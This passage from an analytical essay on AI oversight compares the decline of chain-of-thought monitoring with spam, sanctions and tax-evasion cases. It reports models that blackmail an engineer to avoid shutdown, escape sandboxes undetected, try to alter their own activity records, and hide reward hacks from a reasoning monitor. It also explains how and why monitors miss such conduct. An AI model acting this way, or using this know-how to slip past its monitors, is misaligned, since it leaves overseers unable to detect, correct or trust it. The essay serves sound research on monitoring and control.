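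Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. In tests quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

However, a model may need to write its plan down to carry it out, whereas a seller can drop the word "cure" without affecting the ointment. Standard models do a fixed amount of computation for each word they produce, so for a long chain of steps they have to write out intermediate results and read them back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says that standard designs can't perform long sequences of reasoning in any other way. If so, a model that left the incriminating steps out of its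 written reasoning would often fail at a difficult plan.

Several results support this. In March 2026, OpenAI called models' low scores on controlling their reasoning "good news" for monitoring. Larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, but control declined quickly as models reasoned for longer. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Even in AISI's December tests, models struggled to keep specified content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words.

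This protection covers fewer tasks as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without writing to a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Developers lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable, and OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can also do more reasoning without writing it down. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this and urges all leading developers to publish their figures.

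Changes in design can have the same effect. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times and so can take more steps before writing each word. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers prefer designs that need written reasoning, at least until they have other ways to understand what a model is doing. Companies may be reluctant to do this because they would give up some capability while their competitors didn't.

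The cases also predict that checks on facts should last longer than checks on wording, but the evidence for this is mixed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs. A check on wording, such as reading the reasoning, can therefore work better today even if it is declining faster.

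AISI also tested a monitor that was given only a model's actions, using simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a model can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

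The monitor had no outside record and was reading commands that the model had written, much as a US bank's filter read payment messages that a foreign bank had written. The result therefore doesn't show that checks on facts are failing as well. A fairer test would track, for the same models over time, how well a monitor does with the reasoning alone and how well it does with logs that the model can't write.

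*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to misconduct. This fits the prediction, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that more capable models are harder to monitor in every way. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews, warned in May that oversight would probably erode, a prediction that did not require the history of spam. By December, some of the properties that oversight depends on were weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

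### Prediction 2: text adapts to whatever score is rewarded or punished

Once software began counting words from a published list of negative words, companies whose text was often read by software used fewer of them. Google saw something similar in a model, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any product, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

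During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

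These figures suggest that a monitor's count could fall while hacking rises. Suppose the model committed 100 hacks at the start, and the number grew by the same 26% as the associated features. A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of 10%. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) states the general point in its title. Still, this was one small run, and the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks even at the end.

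Conduct can also adapt to a test. Anthropic had found that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The table gives the model's average misconduct rate on three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads.

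| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training a model on dilemmas like those in the tests nearly eliminated misconduct on the tests but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much better in general. Meta's staff created the same problem in Japan by deleting the scam ads that regulators' searches would find.

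The advice examples worked much better, producing the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though they were ordinary conversations and the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. The resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misconduct. The quality of the answers mattered most. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate on the tests was 19% instead of about 1%.

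Adapting to a score can therefore be real improvement, as it partly was for the Italian businesses that declared more revenue to reach a published threshold. Some researchers hope to use this by rewarding models for reasoning that is easy to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability an explicit training goal. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards models based on both a monitor that reads their reasoning and a separate check of the outcome. It then evaluates the models with three other monitors and with new data, which guards against a model that has learned only to satisfy the training monitor.

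Monitors may share the same weaknesses, however, especially if they are all language models. A model might learn to write reasoning that looks candid to all of them. The best safeguard is to know the right answer in advance. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments using coding tasks with known loopholes. Software records whether the model uses a loophole and separately counts how often its reasoning mentions hacking, so researchers can see when the two diverge.

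Other results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning does little harm to monitorability. OpenAI found in December 2025 that training at the scale used then had not meaningfully reduced it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that training on tasks with checkable answers can improve it as a side effect. Both findings are consistent with Google's, because scoring only the final answer does not directly reward or penalize the reasoning.

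One developer accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during training and found no clear drop in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. This result is harder to reconcile with the cases, but the amount of pressure probably matters. A mild or occasional penalty may change the text too little for a test to detect, as when companies removed only about one negative word in 1,000.

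### Prediction 3: misconduct moves to where the monitor does not look

When Ecuador's tax authority made firms report more revenue, they also reported more costs. When Taiwan blocked unverified scam ads, Meta's software showed more of them in other countries. A model's misconduct might similarly move out of its written reasoning, or into kinds of tasks that developers don't test.

Google's training run fits the first possibility. On the same assumption of 100 hacks growing to 126, the number that the model didn't mention would have grown from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. All of the growth was therefore in hacks that a monitor of the reasoning would miss. But unmentioned hacks rose by 35 while mentioned ones fell by only 9, so most of the rise came from additional hacks, not from old ones that the model had stopped mentioning. Any training that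 rewards hacking can increase it, with or without a monitor.

Anthropic's results are weaker evidence of displacement than they first appear. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to almost zero. In very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. This shows that misconduct remained where the training didn't reach. To show displacement, researchers would need to find that the model misbehaved more in those situations after the training than before it.

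Kutasov and colleagues offer an explanation unrelated to monitoring. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. The researchers suspect that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on patterns from the text it first learned from, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced misconduct, even though the tools were of no use there.

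There is also a reason to expect less displacement in models than in firms. A scammer who loses one advertising account still wants the money, so they have a motive to open another. A model may have no such lasting goal. If so, correcting it in one area could improve its behavior in others. In one of Anthropic's experiments, training on documents about its principles and on stories of well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

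That improvement came from teaching the model how to behave in general rather than from penalising it whenever a monitor flagged its output. This suggests that displacement depends on the training method. A penalty tied to one monitor doesn't discourage misbehaviour which that monitor fails to detect, while broader training may make all misbehaviour less likely.

AISI found that models also sometimes behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. 凤凰网 also reports OpenAI's finding that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor.

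Writing less is not misconduct, and a model that thinks about being tested may behave no differently. But such suspicion makes the prediction hard to check. If a model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of 500 runs, only 20 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't, and those may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Prediction 4: the more feedback the writer gets, the faster the check decays

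In the Hotmail experiments, a spammer who could send more than 60,000 test messages needed far less padding than one who could send none. Training can provide much more feedback. If a developer runs a monitor on 64 attempts at each of 10,000 problems and uses its decisions in training, the model learns from 640,000 decisions, about ten times as many as the spammer had.

Google's two training runs are the most direct evidence. Mentions of hacking fell sharply when training put pressure on the reasoning and stayed roughly constant when it didn't. This supports the claim that feedback matters, but it doesn't test the other part of the prediction, that more feedback makes a check decay faster. To test that, a developer would need to repeat the training with the monitor's decisions affecting, for example, 1%, 10% and 100% of the scores.

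Feedback can also reach a model indirectly. A developer might compare several versions of a model and release the one that a monitor flags least often. This is also selection, though it gives far less feedback than scoring every attempt. Later models may also learn about published tests from the web. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so those models could not have recognised it.

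Public scrutiny could have a similar effect. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish their models' internal reasoning, because they might then feel pressure to "sanitize" it. The concern is plausible, since a company would not want customers to read something embarrassing. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the reasoning is as informative as the developer says. As a compromise, developers could show the unedited reasoning to a few outside evaluators and keep the evaluators' assessments out of training.

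Monitors can decay with no feedback at all, which is the main difficulty for this prediction. Models do more reasoning without writing it down because they have become better at predicting text, not because a monitor penalized them for writing it. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not yet exist. Its developers therefore can't have been training it to do well on that test.

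Withholding feedback is therefore likely to slow the decline but not stop it. Secrecy had limits in Ecuador too, where many firms worked out that their profit margin mattered. The Ecuador case has no close parallel to a model's growing ability, because firms don't become many times more capable in a year.

Feedback helps the people running the monitor too. To reduce false positives, AISI repeatedly revised a monitor that detects cheating. It also used examples identified by hand to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower limits. Developers who use a monitor's results to improve the monitor, but not to train the model, get this benefit without teaching the model to evade detection.

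### Prediction 5: outside records and penalties for concealment outlast word-based checks

Iranian customers could leave their country out of a payment form, but their faxes still carried Iran's dialling code. A model's actions can leave similar traces. A configuration error had made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve, and a model tried so persistently to cheat that its attempts set off an alert in AISI's separate security systems. The alert didn't depend on how the model described what it was doing. This is a single incident and doesn't show how many others such systems miss.

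A record is only useful if the model can't change it. OpenAI reported that agents built on GPT-6 Astra had tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of its internal work. Their written reasoning still revealed what they were doing, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any of them had successfully tampered with that reasoning. In at least this instance, contrary to the prediction, the words exposed attempts to alter the records. Developers have good reason to keep both the written reasoning and the activity records for as long as both are informative.

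Many kinds of misconduct also leave no outside record. A network log can show that a model sent a file, but not whether it deliberately gave poor advice or did a piece of research badly. Regulators in Ecuador had the same problem with business expenses. In such cases, a monitor may have little to check besides the model's reasoning and answer. Guan and colleagues found that asking the model follow-up questions can help, though the model also writes the answers to those questions.

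There is much less evidence about penalties for concealment. In the sanctions cases, instructions to remove customers' names became proof of intent and increased the penalties the banks faced. A developer could similarly try deducting more from a model's training score for hidden cheating than for cheating it admits. But the developer can apply the larger deduction only when it discovers the hidden cheating, which limits how well this can work.

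Suppose cheating earns 1 point. If the model admits it, the developer always deducts 1 point, so the model gains nothing. If the model hides it, the developer finds out with probability *q* and deducts *P* points. Hiding is then no better than admitting if

*qP* ≥ 1

If the developer can check only the reasoning, it might discover one hidden case in ten, so the penalty would have to be at least 10 points. If a good outside record raised that to one in two, 2 points would be enough. A smaller penalty also does less damage when the developer mistakes an honest attempt for hidden cheating. If that happens to 2% of honest attempts, the average loss across all honest attempts is 0.2 points under the 10-point penalty and 0.04 under the 2-point penalty.

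Penalties and outside records therefore work best together. Without a good record, a penalty for concealment mostly catches the clumsiest concealment, and training then favours the concealment it misses. In Google's run, pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less often, while its solutions showed more signs of hacking. The outcome check in *Learning to Be Monitored* is one attempt to avoid this, because a model can't earn the full reward through its wording alone.

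A legal penalty could instead fall on the developer. Unlike a model, a company can weigh the risk of a fine before it acts, and it keeps emails and training records that a court can demand. A rule against training models to hide misconduct would so far resemble the rules the banks were caught breaking. It would be harder to apply if a model's reasoning became less informative as a side effect of making the model more capable, because there would be no written order to find.
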